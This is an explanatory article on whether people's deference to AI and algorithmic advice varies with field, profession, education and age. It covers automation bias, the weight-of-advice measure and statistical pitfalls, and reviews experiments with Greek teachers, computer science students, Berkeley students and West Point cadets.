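# Does deference to automated advice vary with field, profession, education and age?

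## Deference to automated advice and how it is measured

Deference to automated advice is how far people move their decisions towards a recommendation, score or answer that they believe comes from an algorithm or AI system and that they are free to reject. A radiologist may defer to a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and a student to a chatbot's answer to a homework question. People sometimes follow such advice when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Hospitals and schools that buy these systems usually count on a person to catch the errors, so it matters whether people's success at catching them varies with field of study, profession, level of education or age.

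The question has no short answer, partly because "trust in AI" covers three different measurements. Surveys record how much people say they trust AI. Surveys and usage logs record how often they use it. Only an experiment, or a record of decisions people made after seeing the advice, shows how far they follow it. These measurements can differ even for one person. For example, a solicitor may tell a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy, use one every morning to draft letters, and then rewrite most of the draft.

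Background traits are also correlated with one another. Engineering graduates differ from history graduates, on average, in sex, pay and hours spent with computers, so a gap in deference between the two groups may not be due to their studying engineering. Even when the cause of a gap is clear, the gap is hard to interpret, because moving towards advice is sometimes sensible and sometimes a mistake.

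### From obedience to automation bias

Research on deference to authority began with human authorities. In experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram first reported in 1963, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another person electric shocks of rising strength. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and 65% of them continued to the strongest one. When someone who seemed to be an ordinary member of the public gave the orders, 20% did. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling later found that 21 of 22 nurses were ready to give a dangerous overdose, against official guidance, because a doctor had asked for it.

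Psychologists use the term "authority bias" for giving a statement more weight than its content or track record warrants because of who or what made it. For example, a patient might take a surgeon's tip about shares more seriously than the same tip from a neighbour. Milgram's experiments are an imperfect model for advice from a machine, because the volunteers were obeying orders, which they could do without believing what they were told, and nobody has to obey a chatbot. Still, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that several writers worry clinicians will treat the output of a medical system as an "epistemic authority", a source whose word is in itself a reason to believe, and will follow it without asking whether it is plausible. This hypothesis about how clinicians think needs measurements to support it.

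The error those writers fear is automation bias, which means following automated advice that is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A driver who follows a navigation app onto a closed road makes the first kind of mistake. Someone who sends a letter with a misspelt name because the spell-checker did not underline it makes the second. The sender's mistake owes little to authority, because there was no statement to believe and the sender had stopped looking for errors.

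Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting correct automated advice. The same driver makes this error by ignoring the app's correct warning of a traffic jam and gets stuck for an hour.

Two further terms describe a preference between sources. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that is as good or better. For example, a manager might keep trusting interviews despite knowing that a scoring formula has picked better staff. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 described experts' scepticism about evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did. Such stories became accepted wisdom decades before anyone tested them. Logg and colleagues coined the term algorithm appreciation for giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.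 For example, a homeowner might revise a guess at the value of their house further towards a website's figure than towards the same figure from a friend.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the laboratory work on advice uses the judge-advisor system, a procedure that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone, usually with a number. The judge then sees the advisor's answer and gives a final one, which may match the first answer, the advice or neither. Accurate answers often earn a bonus. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again.

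Comparing the two answers gives the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 140 has moved 40 of the 100 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it completely. Weights can fall outside that range. A final answer of 90 would give −0.1, and one of 220 would give 1.2. Logg and colleagues, following common practice, reset such values to 0 and 1. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the trial is dropped. A first estimate of 198 is almost as much of a problem, because a shift of two units then counts as complete adoption.

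An average weight also doesn't show how individuals used the advice. The mean is 0.5 if everybody moves halfway to the adviser's number, but also if half the people keep their own number and half copy the adviser's. Participants in these experiments often pick one number or the other.

If the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final answer gives the advice a weight of J² / (J² + A²), where J is the typical size (standard deviation) of the judge's error and A is that of the adviser's. When J and A are equal, the weight is 0.5, the usual benchmark for advice from one other person of similar ability. People mostly give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets from about 17,000 people, reports that people moved an average of 37% of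 the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser was neutral, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

The benchmark depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are, which matters when comparing experts with beginners. A judge whose typical error is 10 should give a weight of only 0.2 to advice from someone whose typical error is 20, so an expert who moves less than a novice may be weighting the advice correctly. Advice that averages 314 independent guesses, each as good as the judge's own, should get a weight of 314/315, or almost 1. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on 314 people's estimates, and told others that it came from one randomly chosen person. The average weight was 0.34 for the algorithm and 0.24 for the person. These participants showed algorithm appreciation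 but still gave the algorithm far too little weight.

When a decision is a choice between two answers rather than a numerical estimate, researchers report a switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, use it for a task in which people label an aircraft friendly or hostile, see a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and may then change their answer. Switching rates are hard to compare because some researchers count all decisions and others count only those in which the advice disagreed with the first answer. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people reversed their choice in about 30% of the trials where advice contradicted them. Such trials made up 36% of the total, so the switching rate over all trials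 was about 11%. Horowitz and Kahn's figure of 23% covers every round with advice, including rounds where the advice agreed. Their participants therefore switched more often when all trials are counted, although comparing 23% with 30% would suggest the opposite.

Neither measure separates deference to a machine from deference to advice in general. A person who moves 0.4 of the way towards an algorithm's number might have moved just as far towards a colleague's. Experimenters therefore show everyone the same advice and change only the label saying where it came from. The resulting difference is the label effect. In the photograph task, participants gave the 163-pound estimate a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people, a label effect of 0.15. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson,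 2021) used the same method with photographs of crowds, attributing one set of numbers either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 people.

A label effect can also go against the machine. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same piece of advice as less effective, less authentic and of lower quality when they knew that ChatGPT had written it. These ratings may not match how far people would shift their own judgment toward the advice. The label effect also doesn't measure overall deference, because it is zero both in a group that ignores all advice and in a group that believes all of it.

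### When deference is a mistake

Whether high deference amounts to gullibility depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose two groups answer questions that each have two possible answers. The trusting group's final answers match the advice 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. For the wary group, the figures are 50% and 30%. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the trusting group gets 76% of the questions right and the wary group 52%. If the advice is right only 30% of the time, the trusting group gets 52% right and the wary group 64%. Each group's habits are the same in both cases, so which group appears biased depends on the quality of the advice.

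Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as reliance beyond what the system's reliability justifies. By that definition, someone who is right 70% of the time alone shows no bias in always following a system that is right 95% of the time, even in the 5% of cases where the system is wrong. Most experiments use a narrower definition that is easier to measure, and count how often people follow wrong advice. But that count means little without a count of how often the same people were right to follow the advice.

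The choice of advice limits what an experiment can detect. In Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments, the advice was always the true answer. This design can reveal under-reliance but not automation bias, because participants never have a wrong answer to follow. In a third experiment, the researchers made half of the advice 100% too high. Bad advice lowered the weight participants gave to the crowd by 11 percentage points and to the algorithm by more than 14. People who initially favor an algorithm can thus discount it more sharply for bad advice, at least when the error is large enough to notice.

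Experiments that show people a wrong answer and vary its stated source come closest to testing authority bias towards machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) attached a deliberately wrong score to student work and told education experts that either a person or an AI had given it. The teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand when they thought it was the AI's, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The work and the score were the same under both labels, so the difference was due to the stated source.

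### Why groups might differ

Knowledge of AI is usually the first explanation people think of for differences in deference, but it could either raise or lower deference. Someone who has built AI systems knows how they fail, which should lower deference, and also knows what they do well, which should raise it. Horowitz and Kahn expect deference to rise and then fall as knowledge grows, because they think a little knowledge gives people more confidence than it justifies. If they are right, a comparison of "technical" and "non-technical" people could find more deference in either group, depending on how much each group knows.

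Confidence in one's own skill gives a clearer prediction, because people who think they can do a task should take less advice from anyone. *Receiving other people's advice*, a set of experiments on human advisers, found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. Even people with no special skill are less willing to give up their own estimate than someone else's. In a forecasting task with a bonus for accuracy, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66% of a separate group chose it over their own. A profession that defers little to AI may therefore just be confident in its own skill. Researchers can test this by giving its members the same advice labelled as human. If they discount that too, their attitude to machines explains little of their low deference to AI.

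A third possibility is that deference depends on the task. Some questions, such as a weight or next week's sales, have an answer that anyone can check later. On others, such as the merit of an essay or a fair sentence for a crime, competent people can disagree. Logg and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable with algorithms where there is a concrete external standard of accuracy. People in different fields face these two kinds of question in different proportions, so a philosopher and an accountant could have the same attitude to machines and still defer at different rates in their daily work. A question can be difficult without being ambiguous, however. Counting the people in a packed photograph is hard but has a definite answer, and Bogert and colleagues found that the label effect in favour of the algorithm grew as the pictures got harder.

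Accountability for errors could also increase or reduce deference. A doctor who signs a report and may have to defend it in court has a reason to check the program's suggestion carefully, but also a reason to accept it, since overruling a correct warning looks worse afterwards than following a mistaken one. Which reason is stronger depends on whom the hospital or the court blames. A laboratory task that offers a raffle ticket for a prize creates little of this pressure, so professional differences that stem from it would show up in working records but not in most experiments.

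In all four reasons, "field" can mean either the field a person trained in or the field a question belongs to. If engineers defer less than lawyers on a question about bridge loads, they may just know more about bridges, and lawyers might defer less on a question about contract law. Separating the two meanings requires an experiment in which people from several fields answer questions from several fields. If engineers defer less in general, the difference would appear on every question, while an effect of expertise would appear only on engineering questions.

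In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals and members of the public forecast two geopolitical events, which fell within the professionals' field, and also estimated a person's weight and forecast Tesla's deliveries, which did not. The experiment only partly separates profession from other background differences, because 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public sample.

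### Comparing two groups

Studies of deference use different scales, so their results are usually compared using the standardised difference, or Cohen's d. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individuals around their group's average. In the photograph task, the label effect was 0.15 and the standard deviation of individual weights was about 0.36, so the standardised difference was 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a small effect can have large consequences.

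A standardised difference is more informative when converted into the probability that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group. That probability is 50% at a difference of zero, about 56% at 0.2 and 57% at 0.25. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) gives 0.25 as the median in a sample of psychology studies. The calculation divides the standardised difference by the square root of two and looks up the result on the normal curve, so it is approximate for weights of advice, which cluster at 0 and 1. If, for example, business graduates deferred more than science graduates by 0.2, the science graduate would still be the more deferential in about 44 of 100 random pairs. A gap of that size might matter to a company with ten thousand employees, but it would be nearly useless for predicting how any one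 of them will behave.

A common mistake is to treat an effect that is statistically significant in one group but not in another as good evidence of a gap between them. Suppose an experiment finds a label effect of 0.5 standard deviations among engineering graduates and 0.2 among humanities graduates. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would typically throw it off by about that much. The engineers' effect is more than three standard errors from zero and highly significant, while the humanities graduates' effect is 1.3 standard errors from zero and not significant. These two results don't show that the label sways engineers but not humanities graduates.

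The figures do not support this claim, which is about the difference between the groups. That difference is 0.3, and its standard error, which combines the uncertainty of both estimates, is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21. The difference is therefore only 1.4 standard errors from zero, short of the conventional threshold of about two. The data are compatible with anything from an effect 0.12 larger among the humanities graduates to one 0.72 larger among the engineers. Gelman and Stern (2006) make the general point in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

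The remedy is an interaction test, which directly tests whether the effect differs between the groups. Researchers often leave it out. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that needed such a test to show that males and females respond differently to a treatment, and found it in 29% of cases. In the rest, researchers most often noted that one sex had a significant result and the other did not.

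A non-significant interaction test also does not prove that two groups are alike. In the invented experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 would require about four times as many participants. Few researchers recruit that many when field of study or profession is a side question, and a sample large enough to establish a label effect can easily be too small to show whom it affects most.

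## Experiments that compare subject fields

In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers saw a wrong mark labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. The label changed how humanities teachers marked but had no detectable effect on teachers of mathematics and science. This is the most direct evidence so far that deference to a machine varies with subject field, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the groups differ. Two smaller experiments, one with computer science students and one mostly with business students, help in judging what might explain any difference.

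### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher read one student's answer to an exercise, with a checklist showing which of its five parts were right. The answer came with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to a colleague for some teachers and to an AI grading system for others.

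The mark was always 5, which was three points from the true mark. For about half the teachers, the checklist showed four right parts, so the true mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, it showed one right part, so the true mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the true mark. When the true mark was 8, a teacher who kept the 5 had a remaining error of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a remaining error of 1.

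When the mark was too harsh, the average remaining error was 1.384 points if the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.584 if it was labelled as an AI's, a raw difference of 0.200 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas and colleagues estimated the label's effect at 0.300 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.104 to 0.496. The 22% repeated in news reports comes from this adjusted estimate. Random assignment already makes the two groups of teachers comparable on average, so the adjustment should mostly make the estimate more precise. But it raised the estimate by half, and the true effect may be closer to the raw difference. Judging from the width of the interval, even 0.300 points is only about 0.2 standard deviations.

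When the mark was too generous, the average remaining error was 1.930 points under the colleague's label and 1.813 under the AI's. The adjusted difference was −0.108, with an interval from −0.627 to 0.412. This is weak evidence that the label makes no difference to generous marks, because the interval includes the 0.300 found for harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues report that the label effect differs significantly between harsh and generous marks in a model that combines all the teachers. But the two published estimates are only 1.4 standard errors apart if they are treated as independent. The contrast between harsh and generous marks, which is central to the paper's account, therefore looks less secure than the result for harsh marks alone.

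The experiment had no group of teachers who marked the work without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the 1.384 points is due to deference to a colleague and how much to the teachers' own view of what four right parts out of five deserve. It also couldn't detect under-reliance, because the suggestion was always wrong.

The teachers' opinions of AI did not match their marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 on average, and the ethical acceptability of doing so at −1.33. Yet nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said the gap between what teachers said and what they did was the most surprising finding.

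### Which teachers the label affected

Goulas and colleagues then estimated the label effect separately for different kinds of teacher. They found the following effects for harsh marks, where p is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the label had no effect.

| Trait | Group with the larger estimate | Label effect in points | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Humanities | 0.533 (p < 0.001) | STEM: indistinguishable from zero |
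| Age | Under 51 | 0.463 (p < 0.001) | Older: indistinguishable from zero |
| Education | Master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 (p < 0.001) | Bachelor's degree only: indistinguishable from zero |
| Self-rated technological literacy | High | 0.486 (p < 0.05) | Low: indistinguishable from zero |
| Sex | Men | 0.394 | Women: 0.260 |

For generous marks, the label had no significant effect in any of these groups. The label effect also did not vary significantly with teaching experience, study abroad, school location or how leniently a teacher had marked an earlier exercise.

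Some of the group names are misleading. The average teacher in the sample was nearly 50, about ten years older than Greek schoolteachers in general, so the "younger" group includes people with decades of experience. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, which means a teacher in the "low" group could be fairly confident with computers.

The interaction tests matter more than the separate estimates. In the article, Goulas and colleagues report a clear result only for sex, where the difference is not significant. They put the other tests in a supplement and summarise them cautiously, saying that the estimates suggest differences but the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, such as age. Checking for overlap does not replace a test, though, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little.

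The age split divides the sample near its median, so the overall effect of 0.300 should be roughly the average of the effects in the two halves. The effect among older teachers would then be about 0.14, or 0.33 less than among younger ones. The overall estimate has a standard error of 0.10, which implies standard errors of about 0.14 for each half and 0.20 for the difference between them. The difference is therefore about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which falls short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance and is consistent with the authors' warning.

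The evidence for a difference between humanities and STEM teachers is suggestive at best. The humanities estimate is 0.533 with a p-value below 0.001, so its standard error is at most 0.16. Assuming the STEM estimate is about as precise, the two are about 2.3 standard errors apart if the STEM estimate is exactly zero, which is enough to be significant. If it is 0.15, which is also "small", they are only about 1.7 standard errors apart, which is not enough.

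The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. Goulas and colleagues looked at nine traits. Even if none of them made any difference, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Researchers can reduce this problem by specifying their main comparisons in advance. The experiment's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), lists the comparison between the human and AI labels, but its public part mentions no comparison between groups of teachers.

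Even a reliable difference in label effects would not show that humanities teachers defer more to AI than STEM teachers do. Suppose that humanities teachers leave 1.0 points of error under a colleague's label and 1.5 under an AI's, while STEM teachers leave 1.6 under both. The humanities teachers would have the larger label effect because they correct colleagues better than they correct the AI, but they would still correct the AI better than the STEM teachers do.

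Each estimate in the table compares a group's response to an AI with the same group's response to a colleague, a point that public accounts of the study tend to miss. The estimates therefore don't support the claim in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers are "the least likely to challenge a harsh AI-generated grade". Testing that claim would require comparing the groups' remaining errors under the AI label alone.

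### Do ambiguous marking criteria explain the difference?

Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers are used to marking more subjectively, and that algorithmic advice may influence teachers more when the criteria are ambiguous. This is plausible, because a history teacher unsure whether an essay deserves a 6 or an 8 has more reason to look at someone else's mark than a mathematics teacher checking a sum.

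The experiment is a poor test of this explanation, however, because the marking criteria were not ambiguous. Humanities teachers saw the same kind of checklist as everyone else, and the paper acknowledges that it made the correct mark easy to infer. For example, an answer with four of its five parts right should get 8 out of 10. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, in which years of subjective marking give teachers a habit of deferring even when the answer is plain, but the experiment did not measure such habits.

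The results for generous marks also fit the ambiguity explanation poorly. If ambiguity made humanities teachers rely on the AI, it should have done so whether the AI marked too harshly or too generously. Goulas and colleagues found no significant effect of the label among humanities teachers for generous marks, although these estimates are imprecise.

Logg and colleagues proposed that people are more comfortable with algorithms where there is a concrete standard of accuracy. That would predict the opposite pattern, with mathematics teachers more deferential than theology teachers. One of the Greek teachers similarly wrote that AI is "fair and accurate in science subjects" but not good at grading in the humanities. If many humanities teachers think this way, the larger effect of the label on them is even more puzzling.

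After giving their own mark, teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label effect for harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the ratings overlap. They interpret the results as showing that teachers left the strict AI's mark alone because they saw the AI as competent, and they report suggestive evidence that this mechanism is stronger among humanities teachers.

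That interpretation conflicts with another result in the same article, where teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, teachers cannot have deferred to the AI because the label made it seem more able. The 73% can be right only if teachers with a lower opinion of the grader corrected it less, which is the opposite of the article's explanation. The order of the questions is also a problem, because teachers who have just left a mark in place may rate the grader more highly to justify their decision.

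A simpler explanation for the humanities teachers' larger label effect might be that they marked exercises outside their own subjects. The researchers classed teachers of theology, art, sociology and economics as "humanities". They put teachers of Greek in a third category, "Primary/Other", with primary school teachers and those in technical institutions. But the exercises listed were in mathematics, science, Ancient Greek and Modern Greek, so mathematics and science teachers apparently marked work in or close to their own subject, while economics and theology teachers did not. People generally take more advice on unfamiliar questions. This explanation is a guess, but the published results cannot rule it out, because they do not compare humanities and STEM teachers on the same exercise.

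The categories also prevent any conclusion about business. Economics is the closest subject in the sample, but the published estimate combines economics teachers with theologians and artists. The experiment does not isolate engineers either. Its STEM group teaches science, mathematics and computing to schoolchildren, which has little in common with engineering work.

### Security and machine-learning experience

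Differences in training can also matter within a single field. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students in computer science eight reports on software flaws, adapted from those of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The students judged how likely attackers were to exploit each flaw. They came from two universities. One group had studied risk assessment and the other machine learning, and all had received three hours of training in the task the day before.

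Each report included a recommendation to treat the likelihood as medium or high. The researchers attributed half the recommendations to "A. Milliband", a human analyst with over 15 years' experience, and half to "HackHunter", a machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. They also reversed half the recommendations, so that these contradicted the Centre's assessment.

The students were more likely to disagree with a recommendation from the algorithm than with one from the human analyst. The odds of disagreement (the probability of disagreeing divided by the probability of agreeing) were 1.9 times as high for the algorithm, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.8. For example, if students rejected 35% of the human's recommendations, they would reject about 51% of the algorithm's. These technically trained students showed algorithm aversion, whereas the Greek teachers gave a harsh AI more leeway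 than a colleague. The two tasks differ in too many ways for us to conclude much about computer scientists and teachers from this contrast, but it is evidence against any simple rule that technical people trust machines more.

Van Gerwen and colleagues also asked what the students had experience in:

| Experience | Odds of disagreeing, compared with students without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
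| Machine learning | 1.14 times as high | 0.75 to 1.72 |
| Security | 0.49 times as high | 0.31 to 0.78 |

Machine-learning experience had no detectable effect, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. It includes odds from 25% lower to 70% higher.

Security experience, by contrast, roughly halved the odds of disagreeing with the recommendation. This is surprising, because experiments with human advisers have found that more knowledgeable people discount advice more. Students who knew the subject may have recognised good recommendations, but the researchers found no significant sign that they agreed more when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. Alternatively, a little security training may teach students to respect official-looking assessments. None of the students was a working analyst, and their expertise was roughly what a course or two would provide.

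Both estimates combine the human's and the algorithm's recommendations, so they measure willingness to agree with advice in general and do not show whether machine-learning experience changes how people respond to an algorithm in particular. Students with only security experience and students with only machine-learning experience gave statistically equivalent ratings of how biased the recommendations seemed. However, these ratings do not establish whether the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice, because a student can find a recommendation unbiased and still reject it.

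The security result is also less certain than its interval suggests. The 57 students made 456 decisions, and the regression that van Gerwen and colleagues describe treats those decisions as independent. Eight answers from one cautious student are much weaker evidence about security training than eight answers from eight students. The two kinds of training were also concentrated in different universities, so a difference between the courses could be mistaken for a difference in expertise. Van Gerwen and colleagues call the work a preliminary "plausibility probe" and want to see it repeated with professionals.

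### Business students and questions from 25 subjects

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) provides early evidence on whether deference varies with the subject of the question. In April 2023, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them studying business, together answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 subjects, including physics, microeconomics, history and philosophy. For each question, they first divided 100% among the four possible answers according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, and could revise their percentages. About half the students thought the answer came from an "AI chatbot", and the rest thought it came from an "expert".

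Zhang adapted the weight of advice to these percentages by dividing the rise in a student's confidence in the advised answer by the largest possible rise. A student whose confidence rose from 20% to 60% gained 40 of a possible 80 points, which gave a weight of 0.5.

Students gave more weight to advice on subjects they were uncomfortable with than on subjects they were comfortable with. The difference was 0.061 (interval 0.022 to 0.101), or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small effect. This is probably an underestimate, because Zhang measured comfort in eight broad areas rather than for each subject. For example, a student's rating for "biological sciences" was also used for chemistry and psychology.

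Students were right to take more advice on unfamiliar subjects. Before seeing the advice, they got 46% of questions right in comfortable subjects and 38% in uncomfortable ones, while the model got 64% right overall. Their main mistake was relying on the advice too little. Zhang calculated that they would have scored best by giving the advice a uniform weight of 0.61, but their average weight was 0.37. Current models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, so students who were as reluctant today would miss out on a larger improvement in their score.

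The students also misjudged which subjects the model was good at. They overestimated its accuracy in elementary mathematics and underestimated it in 10 of the 25 subjects, including history, government and geography. This resembles the Greek teacher's view that AI suits the sciences. Yet the students gave the mathematics advice less weight than advice on most other subjects, probably because they felt able to do elementary mathematics themselves. People can therefore rate a machine's accuracy on a question highly and still give its advice relatively little weight.

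The label made little difference. Without a written explanation, advice labelled "AI chatbot" got a weight 0.027 higher than advice labelled "expert" (interval −0.089 to 0.143). This interval includes the 0.10 label effect that Logg and colleagues found when they compared an algorithm with one randomly chosen person, so the two results are compatible.

Zhang also asked participants about their previous use of chatbots, on a five-step scale from never having heard of them to having used them to answer multiple-choice questions. Each step up was associated with 0.050 more weight on advice from a chatbot, a marginally significant result, while the effect for advice from an expert was not significant. Zhang concludes that familiarity matters more for advice from a chatbot, but the interaction test does not support this, since the difference between the two effects is 0.033 with a standard error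 of 0.036. People who are more familiar with chatbots may just be more willing to take advice from anyone.

These results show that the same students defer by different amounts depending on the subject of the question. They do not show how business students compare with anyone else. Zhang recorded the students' majors, and a few studied computer science, electrical engineering or data science, but Zhang leaves comparing majors to future research. With so few technical students, such a comparison could have detected only a very large gap.

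### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments gives engineers, business graduates and humanities graduates the same advice on the same questions, so readers can only infer whether an engineer is harder to mislead than a historian. The experiments tested schoolteachers who marked different exercises, computer scientists with different specialisms, and business students alongside very few participants from other fields. Surveys of students compare disciplines, but they record how often people say they use AI, not whether they defer to its advice.

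A proper comparison would need to give people from several fields questions from all of those fields, include both correct and incorrect advice, and use a large sample. Suppose people in two fields differ on average by 0.2 standard deviations in how far they follow AI advice. An experiment with one decision per person would need almost 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. To detect a difference of the same size in the label effect, it would need more than 3,000, because it would have to compare two differences. The Greek experiment had 677 teachers in its harsh condition, spread over three categories of subject. Asking each person many questions would reduce the number of people needed, but there would still have to be enough to represent each field fairly.

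In such a comparison, people who know the task better can easily appear more resistant to AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the laypeople made more wrong decisions than the tutors, on average and in most versions of the task. The study counts every such decision as over-reliance. But a tutor who knows the right answer avoids the error whatever the AI suggests, and a layperson might have made it without any AI. Wrong suggestions did raise the error rate compared with a control group who saw none. To attribute the gap between tutors and laypeople to deference, one would need to know whether the suggestions raised the error rate more among the laypeople.

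The team behind the Greek experiment has registered a study, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that would fix several of that experiment's weaknesses. About 1,500 teachers would each mark several pieces of work, and would do a third of the marking without any AI suggestion. For some pieces, the researchers would vary whether the suggestion is accurate, so that they could measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance. This time the registration lists subject area, experience and previous use of AI as traits to explore.

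Measuring the effect of training in AI requires a different design, because people who choose to study AI differ from those who don't. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, have registered a trial of an AI training programme for teachers, who take a survey when they complete the programme in week 8. The survey includes marking scenarios in which the AI's recommendations vary in strictness, so it could show whether trained teachers still leave mistakes uncorrected when the AI marks harshly.

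## Experiments that compare professionals with laypeople

Professionals ought to notice a machine's mistakes more often than laypeople do, because they work with similar problems every day. But they are also likely to be more confident, which can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. To separate these effects, an experiment needs to include both correct and incorrect advice and measure how well each group does without any. Most experiments comparing professionals with laypeople fall short on one of these points. In most of them, professionals moved less towards the advice than laypeople did, but it is much less clear whether they were better at identifying incorrect advice.

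### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task that 702 members of the public had done three years earlier. The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. About 45% of those invited took part, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make the sample comparable to the cadets.

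Participants labeled an aircraft friendly or hostile by checking its wings and tail against a guide, and could revise their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They received advice in most of the ten rounds, and it was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

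The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (model's prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

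The cadets' rate of automation bias is less than half the public's in both rows. The rates in the bottom row are about twice those in the top row because the top row includes the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. Those rounds were about half of the total. The model used for the bottom row leaves them out and also adjusts for sex, age, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, are the better measure of how often people follow bad advice.

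In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the public's, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.81. This is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference. The interval is wide because the cadets switched to wrong advice only 20 times in all.

The nearly identical figures for correct advice don't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups under-relied equally. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and the number of rounds in their calculation matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who correctly called a plane friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. This would explain why the rate is so high, since 45.1% of all rounds is about 90% of the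 rounds with correct advice if the AI was right half the time.

A better measure would use only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The published figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. On those assumptions, cadets would have switched their answer about 50% of the time when contradicted by correct advice and 10% when contradicted by wrong advice. The public would have switched about 20% of the time when the advice was correct and 35% when it was wrong.

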